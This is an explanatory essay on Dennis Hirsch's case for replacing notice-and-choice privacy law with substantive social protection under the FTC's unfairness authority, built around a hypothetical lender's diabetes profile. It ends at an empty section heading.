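# Dennis Hirsch on moving privacy law from individual control to social protection

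## Hirsch's article and its case against notice and choice

*From Individual Control to Social Protection* (2020) is a law review article by Dennis Hirsch, a professor of law and of computer science at Ohio State University. It appeared in volume 79 of the *Maryland Law Review*, starting at page 439. The article is about the facts that companies infer about people, rather than the facts people hand over. Hirsch argues that privacy law cannot deal with these inferences by giving each person control over their own data, an approach he calls the control paradigm. He wants public authorities to set substantive standards for what companies may do with data, whatever individuals have agreed to, which is what the title means by "social protection". Hirsch thinks this needs no new legislation, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency and main federal privacy enforcer,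 can already prohibit unfair business practices. His Ohio State faculty page, *Dennis Hirsch, B.A., J.D*, lists the article as one inspiration for the Algorithmic Fairness Act, a 2020 Senate bill.

The control paradigm works mainly through notice and choice: a company may use personal data if it tells people what it does and lets them accept or refuse, as when they click "I agree" under a privacy policy. Pałka (2020), in *Data Management Law for the 2020s*, traces this rule to a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The committee foresaw that organisations would combine records from different sources and use them to influence people. It asked for legislation that would open data practices to public oversight, so that citizens could debate the limits. On Pałka's account, the United States ended up with a more limited approach that left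 each consumer to deal with each company alone. It took shape in the 1990s, when faith in markets and self-regulation was strong.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, and her former colleagues Levine and Nguyen give a similar history in *After Notice and Choice*. They attribute the agency's long reliance on notice and choice to outdated assumptions that markets correct themselves. They are hardly neutral, since they tried to move the agency away from that approach, but Pałka gave much the same account before Khan became chair.

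### How a lender finds the diabetics

Predictive analytics uses statistical correlations, which machine learning now usually finds, to infer facts about people or forecast what they will do. In a 2014 opinion piece, *Unfair! Or Is It?*, Hirsch gave the example of diabetes. Analysts start with a database of unnamed people, some of whom have the disease. For each person, it holds details from web browsing, supermarket purchases and public records. The analysts combine the details that are more common among the diabetics than among everyone else into a profile. They then search the general population for people who match the profile, and a lender can turn those people down.

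The purchases and page visits in this story are surface data, information that people knowingly disclose or leave behind. The likely diabetes is latent data, which the company infers, since nobody has told the lender about an illness. Some of the people who match are already ill, some will fall ill later, and others never will, perhaps because they have been looking after themselves.

A health service could use the same profile to offer preventive care, and Hirsch (2015), in *That's Unfair! Or is it?*, cites a project by a New York hospital and a health insurer to do roughly that. The refusing lender is hypothetical but realistic. Hirsch also cites a 2010 newspaper report that several large insurers were testing whether consumer data could identify applicants likely to suffer from high blood pressure, depression or diabetes. He admits that the lender has a case, because credit gets cheaper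 for everyone else if the sorting works. So the example is deliberately hard, and a rule against all such inferences would block the preventive care as well as the refusals.

### The argument

Laid out in steps, the case against notice and choice in *From Individual Control to Social Protection* looks like this:

1. Choice protects people only if they can foresee, at least roughly, what disclosure will lead to.
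2. People cannot foresee what latent data a company will draw from their surface data.
3. So their consent to sharing the surface data is not a meaningful choice.
4. The practice also creates threats of bias, manipulation and procedural unfairness. These go beyond the interests that individual control is meant to safeguard, so better consent would not cure them.

The claim about threats does not depend on the claim about foresight. Someone who thinks people could learn to predict what companies infer about them might still agree that a biased lending model is wrong, no matter how many borrowers have agreed to it.

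Hirsch developed his point about foresight in stages. In 2014 he stressed that analysts often cannot say in advance how they will use data, so companies have nothing definite to put in a notice. By *Data Ethics* (Hirsch, 2019), his emphasis had shifted to individuals, who do not know which latent facts they reveal along with the surface ones. Each kind of ignorance makes the other worse. For *Business Data Ethics* (2024), Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues interviewed 23 privacy officers, lawyers and advisers between 2017 and 2019. One said that a company wanting valid consent would have to ask for agreement to "everything that we possibly ever might want to do with this data". The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and the interviewees already worked on data ethics, so their views cannot be generalized to business at large. Still, many had built careers on compliance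 with privacy law, and they said that compliance was no longer enough.

### Can people see it coming?

Hirsch retells the story that most discussions of this question start with, which Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times* in 2012. Target, the American retail chain, wanted to reach expectant mothers before its competitors did. It compared its purchase records with public birth listings and its own baby-shower registries, and found about two dozen products that women tended to buy in the months before giving birth, including unscented lotion, calcium supplements and hand sanitiser. Customers who bought many of these products got a high "pregnancy prediction score" and baby coupons in the mail. Some months later, a man complained at a store that his teenage daughter was getting such coupons. The manager apologised and later phoned to apologise again, but by then the father had learned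 that she was pregnant.

The story about the father may not be reliable, since Duhigg heard it from a store employee and Target disputed the accuracy of his reporting without giving details. Even if it is true, one correct guess doesn't show how many women got the coupons by mistake, and the score may not have triggered this mailing. The account of how Target built the score matters more to Hirsch's argument. The score works like the diabetes profile, and few people buying hand sanitiser would think they were revealing a pregnancy.

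A year later, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published better evidence from a study of about 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes, filled in demographic profiles and taken psychological tests. The researchers reduced the table of who liked what to a smaller set of underlying dimensions, used those in ordinary regression models to predict the volunteers' traits, and compared the predictions with what the volunteers had reported. The models distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, Black from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. Some of the predictive likes had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted. For example, liking curly fries was associated with high intelligence.

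The 88% means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It does not mean that 88% of the men the model flags are gay. When a trait is uncommon, a model this accurate often flags more people without the trait than with it. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants will develop diabetes, and its diabetes profile is as accurate as this model. The lender could then set the cut-off to catch about 80% of the future diabetics while wrongly flagging about 20% of the other applicants. It would refuse 80 future diabetics and 180 of the 900 people who will never have diabetes, so more than two-thirds of those it refused would be healthy.

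Language models have made this kind of inference much easier since Kosinski's study. His team needed thousands of volunteers with known traits before it could predict anything, whereas a general-purpose chatbot needs no such database. *Position* (2025) reviews work in which language models infer location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. It also describes an April 2025 trend of uploading photos of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place correctly. The models can also make systematic errors. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a model estimated people's monthly income from their Google searches. It mistook high earners for middle earners because they also search for bus routes and homework help, and it mistook students for wealthy people when they searched for expensive goods. People trying to foresee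 what a company will infer about them therefore have to anticipate its errors too.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can anticipate the inferences that companies are able to draw. They showed 240 American adults four short online comments each. Every comment would let a language model infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth, and participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight. They picked out the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for clicking at random. 8% of them got all four comments right, and 14% got none. They did fairly well on location and relationship status, above 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. In one occupation example, the writer says that the people they drove around respected them more for it, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Frequent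 chatbot users did no better than anyone else.

The study has some weaknesses. Its comments were synthetic, and participants may have read a stranger's words less carefully than they would their own. The study also counted anyone who chose the middle of the rating scale as having missed the inference. On the other hand, participants knew that each exercise was about hidden inferences, which ordinary users do not. Written comments are also probably the easy case, because a reader can at least work out afterwards why "driving them around" suggests a taxi. Nothing about unscented lotion or curly fries allows a reader to do the same. People do spot some inferences, so "cannot foresee" is a little too strong as a general statement, but it seems about right for the sort of correlation that goes into the diabetes profile.

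### Three threats that are not about control

In his 2020 article, Hirsch names harmful bias, manipulation and procedural unfairness as threats that the control paradigm cannot address. He defines these threats and gives examples in writings from just before and after the article.

Bias here means that one group, such as a race or sex, is treated worse than others. American law distinguishes deliberate discrimination from neutral-looking rules that harm one group more than others without a good business reason. Predictive models mostly produce the second kind. Amazon once built a tool to sort job applications and trained it on the résumés of its existing staff, who were mainly men. The tool learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges. Hirsch notes that Amazon caught the problem and dropped the project. The diabetes lender would have the same problem if the habits in its profile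 were more common in one ethnic group.

A company manipulates someone when it steers them by exploiting weaknesses it has inferred. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, inferred personality types from Facebook likes and used them to target political advertisements. The advertisements' effect on votes is doubtful. Hirsch and colleagues give a clearer hypothetical example, in which a firm predicts that someone has early-stage dementia before any doctor has diagnosed it, then offers them a predatory loan.

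Procedural unfairness occurs when a person cannot find out why a decision went against them and cannot contest it, as can happen when an algorithm rules out an employee for promotion. A post on TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, adds that acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check, because an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to show they would have repaid it.

Hirsch argued in 2014 that these injuries are fundamentally a matter of fairness rather than consent, and the CompuCredit case supports him. CompuCredit, which issued credit cards to people with poor credit histories, found that customers who paid for certain things, such as marriage counselling, defaulted more often, and it halved their credit limits. The FTC sued in 2008, but as Hirsch and colleagues point out, the suit was about how the company had misrepresented its scoring. Using the score broke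 no law. If CompuCredit had described its model honestly, the FTC would have had no grounds for complaint, and the couples in counselling would still have had their credit cut.

Some well-informed customers could have paid the counsellor in cash or refused to let the lender see their purchases, as a defender of individual control might point out. But a lender can treat refusal as a bad sign, and then people with nothing to hide will disclose and everyone else will look suspicious. The case for control is strongest against manipulation, which relies on ignorance, because someone who knows why they are seeing an advertisement may find it easier to resist. Consent offers much less protection against bias, since a skewed model still disadvantages an applicant who agreed to its use.

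### Other people's data

Individual consent is open to doubt for another reason, which would hold even if everyone had perfect foresight. As Pałka puts it, "My consent, even well-informed, cannot justify the costs imposed on others." The lender used the records of people with diabetes to learn what diabetics buy, then used that knowledge against an applicant who was not one of those people. The people whose records it used may have freely agreed, with full understanding, to share them, perhaps for medical research, but the applicant had no say.

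Salomé Viljoen makes a related argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes the vertical relation between a user and the company that collects the data from the horizontal relations among people who share a feature the data reveals, and she criticizes the law for focusing mostly on the vertical one. Removing names from the data does not solve the problem. Mühlhoff (2022) observes that firms use anonymised data from many people to build models that make predictions about someone else, and that European data protection law leaves this use largely unregulated. Sometimes there is virtually no vertical relation. A Jotwell review of work by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman contrasts Target, which dealt with its own customers, with Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service for the police by scraping millions of photos from social networks, though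 the people in them had never dealt with the company.

This argument may prove too much. Nearly all medical knowledge comes from some people's data and applies to others, and hardly anyone thinks that is wrong. So the fact that my data reveals something about you cannot be an injury in itself. It becomes one when somebody uses the knowledge badly, which means we still have to decide which uses are bad. The argument does establish that the individual signing the consent form is the wrong person to decide for everyone affected.

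### Repairing control

Rubinstein (2012), in *Big Data*, saw the problem but thought a new kind of business could rescue individual control through what he called a "control shift". Individuals, rather than firms, would decide how their data is collected and used. They would also share in the profits, which would give them a reason to learn what happens to their data. This is a more serious proposal than a shorter privacy policy. Our loan applicant could let a supermarket use her purchases for discounts and forbid a lender to use them for anything. But having a reason to learn about her data would not necessarily let her foresee how it might be used, and she would still have no say over the profile that other people's data had made possible.

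Wang's team told participants which attribute a model could infer from a comment, then had them try to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details from text, succeeded at most 24% of the time, though it was designed for names and addresses rather than indirect clues. Most participants reworded the sentence but left the clue in. A better tool would presumably do better, since even ChatGPT was given only a simple prompt, but participants in this test already knew which attribute to hide.

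The Dutch legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius would keep consent and add to it. In *Informed Consent*, first published in 2015, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) notes that reading every privacy policy would take weeks a year, and that people click through anyway to get what they want now. His model is consumer law, which makes food companies print the calories and also bans some ingredients. He suggests that lawmakers consider prohibiting the use of health data in targeted advertising even where people have explicitly agreed. He also warns against regulating only how firms use data while leaving collection free, since people who suspect that someone is watching may change their behaviour before anyone uses the data.

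This is the most persuasive version of the case for control, partly because it includes Hirsch's main point, that some protections must hold whatever people sign. It keeps notice and choice for decisions that people can actually make, which is compatible with Hirsch's argument. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two of the best-known American privacy scholars, were less accommodating of individual control in 2024. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, Hartzog argued that models of privacy as individual control fail in the digital age, especially with AI, and that the law should instead put substantive obligations on companies. Hirsch had taken a very similar position four years earlier.

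The diabetes problem comes up again when writing such obligations. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a ban on using health data for advertising should cover daily visits to a website with gluten-free recipes. If analysts can infer illness from groceries, almost any shopping list might count as health data, and a ban based on the type of data could cover nearly all the data a shop holds. A rule about what the lender may do with the inference avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide which uses are fair.

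## Four proposals for replacing individual control

By 2020 several scholars had proposed ways of deciding which uses of data are fair. *From Individual Control to Social Protection* discusses, among others, Jack Balkin's information fiduciaries, which start from a relationship of trust; Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which starts from the customs of a social setting; Danielle Citron's technological due process, which starts from the right to a hearing; and Craig Mundie's use-based regulation, which starts from the moment when somebody uses data. Hirsch treats these proposals as attempts to define one new paradigm and evaluates whether each succeeds. The lender that turns down people who match its diabetes profile is a good test for all four, because a replacement for notice and choice ought to settle whether the lender may do this, or at least who gets to decide.

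### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone who must act in good faith toward a person who depends on them, as doctors must toward patients and lawyers toward clients. Balkin (2018) argues in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* that search engines, social networks and internet providers are in a similar position. These companies know a great deal about their users, who cannot monitor them and must trust them to get the service. Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, would therefore give the companies duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Part of the appeal is that this could help answer a First Amendment objection. Companies can argue that using data is protected speech, but states may already regulate what doctors and lawyers do with their patients' and clients' information.

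Online companies would have lighter duties than doctors because they fund their services by making money from data, they want people to express themselves in public, and people don't expect a search engine to warn them about their diet. Balkin's main requirement is that companies "cannot act like con artists", who win people's trust to get information and then use it against them.

It isn't clear who would enforce an information fiduciary's duties. Feld, in *Privacy Legislation, not Common Law Duties*, says that no court has recognised an information fiduciary and thinks the idea works better as a model for legislation. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, proposes letting platforms keep their legal immunity for what users post in exchange for accepting fiduciary duties and allowing regulators to inspect their algorithms. Congress has considered bills along fiduciary lines,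 including the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which contained a duty of loyalty. That bill advanced to the House floor but did not pass. *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries* attributes the failure to provisions that would have overridden stronger state laws, such as California's.

Balkin concluded in 2018 that the fiduciary idea does not cover people who apply for credit, such as the diabetes lender's applicants, because applicant and lender are strangers with no prior relationship of trust. The idea applies more easily to the companies that supply the lender's data. In a 2018 post about Facebook on his blog, Balkinization, he argued that fiduciary duties "run with the data", so a platform must make sure that anyone it shares data with takes on the same duties. A lender that got browsing records from a search engine would then owe the applicant loyalty. If it bought a supermarket's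 purchase records, its duty would depend on whether the supermarket counted as a fiduciary. In *Confiding in Con Men*, Barrett would count ordinary shops as fiduciaries, along with universities and charities.

If the duty does apply to the lender, loyalty still can't mean lending to everyone, because every lender refuses some applicants. It might mean ignoring information that the applicant gave someone else for another purpose, but the lender would still need a way to decide which purposes are too different, and a duty of loyalty doesn't provide one. Barrett argues that lawmakers and courts could shape fiduciary duties to forbid digital discrimination and manipulation. They could, but they would still face the hard decision of whether refusing credit over a predicted illness counts as discrimination, and calling the duty "fiduciary" would not help much with it.

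A duty of loyalty works much better against manipulation. The firm in Hirsch's dementia example would be betraying a customer who trusted it. The idea also fits chatbots well, since people tell them a lot and have a continuing relationship with the company behind them. Hartzog (2023) argued in written answers to the Senate that the more exposed people are to large language models, the more loyalty, care and confidentiality lawmakers should demand.

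The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. They wrote that the model would cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both. If a company earns its money by exploiting what it knows about users, its directors seem to owe conflicting duties to users and shareholders.

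Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that this misdescribes corporate law. He points to asset management, where fiduciary law has already adapted to commercial firms. In a shorter version for the LPE Project, he adds that a company's temptation to serve itself is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. This seems right, since directors already have to obey environmental and labour law even when breaking it would be more profitable, and a duty to users would be another legal limit on how companies make money.

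Khan and Pozen's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that the fiduciary framework invites complacency about the platforms' structural power and could lead people to give up too early on stronger public regulation, as Pozen (2019) summarises it in *Balkanization on Balkinization*. Balkin agrees that privacy law cannot replace competition law and wants reformers to pursue both. Daniel Solove, on TeachPrivacy, replies that the critics took the analogy with doctors and lawyers too literally. That may be so, but with a looser analogy, the settled law on doctors and lawyers offers less guidance about what the new duty forbids.

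Balkin makes a separate proposal, algorithmic nuisance, for people whom fiduciary duties leave out. The name comes from the law that lets neighbours or the state act against a polluter. A factory that takes reasonable care may still harm strangers, and the harm grows as it produces more. Similarly, a lender's model might be a reasonable business choice and still turn away many healthy people. If employers, landlords and insurers buy the same score, those people lose out repeatedly. Balkin would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause others.

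Algorithmic nuisance is closer to Hirsch's social protection than the fiduciary idea is, because it requires neither consent nor a relationship between the company and the person harmed. Under public nuisance law, the state decides whether to sue or write new rules. The lender could presumably keep its profile if it paid for the damage or reduced it. But Balkin counts only "socially unjustified" costs, so someone must still decide which costs are unjustified.

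### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a professor at Cornell Tech, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it fits the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as health care, education or friendship. To describe a flow fully, according to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, you have to specify five things:

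- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions on which the information moves, such as confidentiality.

If one of these changes, a harmless flow of information can become a violation. People who defend street cameras say that any passer-by could see the same things. Nissenbaum replies that, unlike with a passer-by, you can't see who is watching you through the camera. In her view, notice and choice is only a procedure, whereas her norms determine which information may flow where.

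A pharmacy that sent the lender a list of diabetics would clearly break the norms of health care. It is harder to judge a supermarket that sent the lender its customers' purchase records. The supermarket is the sender, the lender is the recipient, and the transmission principle may be a clause in the loyalty card terms that few shoppers have read. Most shoppers would probably be surprised by this flow, which counts against it. A data broker could reply that shops sell purchase records all the time, so the flow follows the norm.

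Nissenbaum can respond that norms must be legitimate and that purposes and values define each setting. But she admits that those purposes are often what people disagree about most. If lending exists to get money to people who will repay it, the diabetes profile may serve that purpose well. If the purpose is health, a rule that makes people nervous about buying glucose tablets looks terrible. The lender's use of the profile belongs to both settings, and the theory gives no obvious way to choose between them.

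Another difficulty is that the likely illness is latent data, so it never flows to the lender from anyone. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which companies infer higher-order data from lower-order data, and asks whether the norms for the lower-order data are enough to govern the inferences. The natural answer within her theory is no, because information type is one of the five things that define a flow. A likely illness is a different type of information from a list of groceries, so it has to satisfy its own norms. Someone could therefore consistently hold that a lender may know what you bought but may not infer an illness from it.

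Nissenbaum is more worried about the bottom of the chain, where companies collect mouse clicks, motion-detector signals and bare GPS coordinates. These seem to have no meaning by themselves, so her privacy norms don't cover them at all. With a modern model, the lender could predict the chance of default directly from clicks and purchases, without first predicting diabetes. It could then turn down the same people without making a health inference they could object to.

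*The Ethics of the Algorithm* also proposes using informational norms to keep predictive analytics under human control. It raises what it calls the obvious objection, that the relevant norms may not exist. Customs take time to form, and people can hardly have customs about inferences they don't know companies are making. A defender can reply that purposes and values let us judge a new practice before any custom has formed. That is a good reply, but someone has to do the judging, and Nissenbaum names no court or agency for this. In 2019 she thought it was too early for recommendations.

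According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, contextual integrity has become a dominant theory, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, but American state privacy laws still mostly rely on notice and choice.

### Technological due process

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, introduced the idea of technological due process in a 2008 article about government agencies. The US Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes away something like a welfare benefit. Agencies had begun to let software make such decisions, and often nobody could explain the results. Citron proposed, among other things, that the software keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the person affected could challenge it.

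The constitutional guarantee of due process restrains only governments, so applying it to private lenders requires new law. Citron and Frank Pasquale argued for similar protections against private scoring systems in 2014. Crawford and Schultz had already proposed a due process framework for what they called predictive privacy harms in *Big Data and Due Process* (2013). They thought existing privacy law missed many of these harms because companies can work from metadata and aggregated findings without showing anyone the original data.

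Under a due process regime, if the lender refused an applicant, it would have to tell her that it had used a prediction, give its reasons, and let her contest them. If they still disagreed, she could go to a court or agency. American credit law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. Due process would add the most to that law where the reasons alone are useless, for example if the letter says only that her "purchase history" counted against her.

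This would help healthy applicants whom the profile flags by mistake. One of them could bring a blood test and get the loan. But she would have to give the lender real medical information to correct its guess, and disclosures like hers make it harder for others to keep their health private.

Notice, reasons and an impartial hearing do not help an applicant who really will develop diabetes. At the hearing, the lender shows that the purchases are hers, that the model works, and that people with her profile default more often, and she still gets no loan. If it is wrong to refuse credit because of a predicted illness, the hearing does not correct that wrong, because it examines whether the lender applied its criterion properly.

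Supporters of due process have two decent answers. First, a company that must state its reasons may drop those it would be embarrassed to give. For example, a lender might stop rejecting applicants it thinks are developing diabetes if it had to tell them that was why. Second, Citron and Pasquale also wanted regulators to test scoring systems for bias, which does not depend on applicants complaining. The second answer is stronger, but it goes beyond procedure because regulators need a standard for what counts as bias.

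Without that kind of public testing, due process relies largely on individuals to contest decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* criticises recent privacy bills for relying on people to achieve social goals by asserting their own rights. A loan applicant who needs money this week will probably try another lender instead of requesting a hearing.

### Use-based regulation

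Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014 that lawmakers should focus less on data collection and more on controlling how data is used. He imagined personal data travelling in an electronic "wrapper" that states the permitted uses. A program would need permission to open the wrapper, and regulators would audit programs and punish misuse.

A use-based rule suits the diabetes example better than the other proposals do, because it can allow preventive care while forbidding the refusals. It would apply whether the lender started from grocery purchases, clicks or a stolen medical file. A rule against using predicted illness in credit decisions would not by itself cover a model that predicts default directly, but lawmakers could word it to include models that have the same effect.

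The Fair Credit Reporting Act already contains a similar rule. Since 2003 it has barred lenders, with exceptions, from using medical information to decide who gets credit. The Act defines medical information as coming from a health care provider or the consumer, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a lender's guess about someone's health based on their groceries. Use-based rules can therefore also have gaps if they define information by its source.

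Mundie's wrapper has its own problem with inferences, because it attaches to the data people supply, not to a profile analysts build from many people's records. Perhaps the profile should inherit the strictest limits on any of those records, but then one person's refusal could block the preventive care.

The larger objection is about who decides which uses are acceptable. If each shopper fills in the list of permitted uses, this is notice and choice again, and shoppers will agree to whatever gets them the discount. If companies fill it in, they are regulating themselves. A legislature could do it, but analysts find new uses faster than legislatures pass laws. Zuiderveen Borgesius also worries that unrestricted collection makes people feel watched, a problem that no rule about use would fully resolve.

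Hirsch had offered his own criterion by 2015. In the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Dennis Hirsch Paper on Big Data and the FTC’s Unfairness Authority*, a use of data is appropriate if its potential benefits outweigh its risks. Decision-makers can use this criterion to identify what to compare, but not to determine how much cheaper credit for most borrowers is worth compared with no credit for people who may fall ill. A lender doing its own weighing will predictably favour the cheaper credit.

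### Who would draw the line?

| Proposal | What it means for the diabetes lender | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information fiduciaries | No duty to a stranger; if a duty applies, loyalty does not settle which refusals are wrong | Courts or lawmakers, with regulators inspecting algorithms |
| Contextual integrity | The inference must fit norms that people dispute or have not yet formed | No particular body |
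| Technological due process | The lender must explain itself and hear objections, but may still refuse | A court or agency, mostly on whether the lender applied its criterion properly |
| Use-based regulation | The lender may not refuse if the rules forbid that use | Whoever writes the rules |

Contextual integrity and use-based regulation directly address whether it is acceptable for a lender to refuse a loan to someone it predicts will develop diabetes, but neither gives a public body the authority to decide. The fiduciary and due process proposals borrow from institutions that already work, but courts developed those institutions to deal with betrayal and error. A lender that correctly predicts an applicant will develop diabetes can refuse the loan without betraying the applicant or making an error.

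The most promising combination is probably a use-based rule, a public agency to decide new cases, and something like Balkin's idea of nuisance to make the agency consider harms to strangers. Congress could create such an agency, though its record on privacy bills is not encouraging. Hirsch suggests that Congress doesn't need to, because the FTC already has the necessary power.

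## The FTC's unfairness test as the new standard

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company deceives people when it misleads them, for example by breaking a promise. If the diabetes lender promised on its website never to use shopping records in credit decisions and then used them, the FTC could sue. As with CompuCredit, the FTC would have no deception claim if the lender described the practice honestly. Hirsch pointed out in 2014 that deception cases support notice and choice by keeping notices honest, without restricting the practices they describe.

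A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1961, a company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. The customers could see what was happening, but the practice was still unfair. Because the FTC can use its unfairness authority even against a practice that a company has fully disclosed, it can set the kind of limit that social protection calls for.

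*From Individual Control to Social Protection* argues that the FTC's unfairness authority is comprehensive, politically legitimate, and usable without a new statute. Hirsch had already described in 2014 and 2015 how it might work.

### The three conditions

The test appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

1. it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
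2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may also consider "established public policies" as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision.

The conditions come from a policy statement that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. Under that statement, trivial and speculative harms don't count, and substantial injury usually involves money, though a small harm to many people can be enough. Hirsch argued in 2015 that losing access to a loan easily qualifies as substantial injury. American law already makes lenders notify people whose credit reports lead to a refusal or a worse price, even though a lender might object that it has taken nothing from anyone, since nobody has a right to a loan. MacCarthy (2010), in *New Directions in Privacy*, takes such notices as a sign that the law counts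 the worse price as a harm, even if the practice does more good than harm overall.

An injury is harder to find if the lender infers diabetes and approves the loan anyway. The applicant may feel that her privacy has been invaded, but she has lost no money. Under the 1980 statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although a footnote allows exceptions in extreme cases. MacCarthy would count an affront to dignity as an injury if most reasonable people would see it as a genuine harm. Hirsch noted this dispute without settling it. A complaint about refused loans does not depend on how the dispute is resolved, but a complaint about the inference alone does, as would a complaint that Target had guessed a customer was pregnant.

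The second condition gives legal weight to the evidence that people can't foresee what companies will infer. The FTC normally expects shoppers to compare offers and avoid bad ones, and it steps in when something prevents them from doing so. An applicant who doesn't know that her grocery purchases affect her application can't protect herself by shopping differently. MacCarthy adds that withholding a fact may not help either, because a company can often infer it from other data.

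She could still try another lender. If only one lender in ten uses the profile, that lender can argue that she could have avoided most of the injury by applying elsewhere. That argument fails if most lenders buy the same score. Hirsch thinks big data's harms clearly meet the test's requirement that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury. That seems right for the inference, but whether she can avoid the refusal depends on how many lenders use the score.

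### Weighing the refusals

The diabetes example becomes difficult under the third condition. Hirsch would have the FTC weigh the refusals against the cheaper credit they make possible, and some invented figures help show what that involves.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and the profile flags 1,500 of them, of whom 600 will develop diabetes. Of the people who fall ill, 8% default on their loans, compared with 4% of the rest. The lender refuses everyone it flags:

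| | Refused | Would have defaulted | Would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will develop diabetes | 600 | 48 | 552 |
| Will never develop it | 900 | 36 | 864 |
| Total | 1,500 | 84 | 1,416 |

The lender avoided 84 defaults, but predicting diabetes accounts for only 24 of them, because a group of 1,500 people who stayed healthy would still have produced 60. To avoid those defaults, the lender turned away 900 people who will never fall ill.

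To estimate how much cheaper credit gets, suppose also that the lender loses $5,000 on each default and earns $250 on each loan that a borrower repays. Lending to the flagged group would earn $354,000 and lose $420,000, so refusing them saves $66,000. If the lender passed the full saving on to the other 8,500 applicants, each would save about $8. The saving is $44 per person refused. If a refusal costs the average person more than that, in higher interest elsewhere or the value of their time, the refusals do more financial harm than good.

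These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the lender earned $300 on each repaid loan, it would make slightly more money by lending to the flagged group than by refusing them, and there would be no saving to pass on. If 30% of the people who fell ill defaulted, refusing the group would save about $759,000, or $89 for each of the other applicants. The FTC would therefore need the lender's actual figures, which it could also use to examine alternatives. In the original example, the lender could break even by charging each flagged borrower who repays about $47 more. Nobody would lose a loan, but flagged borrowers who never fall ill would pay more for theirs.

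Better data would not settle whether losing a loan because of your health is worse than losing it because you missed payments, or whether refusing the 600 is as wrong as refusing the 900. MacCarthy assesses benefits for society as a whole, so they need not go to the people who were harmed, but policymakers can give extra weight to harm to a particular group if they think it deserves it. MacCarthy also points to a harm outside the loan market, which is that people might use the internet much less freely if they knew that lenders studied their online behaviour. The FTC also counts the burdens of intervening, such as paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

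### Taking values from existing law

For these value judgments, Hirsch would have the FTC turn to existing law instead of trying to settle philosophical disputes about privacy and discrimination. His 2015 list of established policies includes constitutional doctrines, privacy and anti-discrimination statutes, state laws about employees' social media posts, and the FTC's own past decisions. Four federal statutes seem most relevant to the lender:

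- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. It would matter a great deal if the profile mostly flagged one ethnic group, but health is not on its list.
- The Americans with Disabilities Act covers disabled people. Hirsch notes that someone who is merely at risk of a heart attack does not meet its definition, and the same presumably goes for predicted diabetes.
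- The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act restricts health insurers and employers. It is a close analogy, because a genetic test can also predict an illness that never arrives.
- The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts lenders' use of medical information, though it may not cover guesses based on groceries.

The last of these is the best evidence against the lender, because Congress has already restricted the use of health information in credit decisions, even when the information is accurate. But the lender can also use the list in its own defence, because Congress left lending out of its law on genetic prediction and health out of its law on credit discrimination. The 1980 statement supports this kind of argument, since it gives the FTC reason to reconsider whether a practice is unfair if a statute affirmatively allows it.

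Hirsch also overstates the role of these policies. He wrote in 2015 that Congress had instructed the FTC to ground its decisions in them, but the Act only permits the FTC to consider them and forbids it to rely mainly on them. The FTC could cite the genetic privacy law to justify giving more weight to refusals based on predicted illness, but it could not ban those refusals mainly because they conflict with the spirit of that law.

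### Why Congress tightened the test

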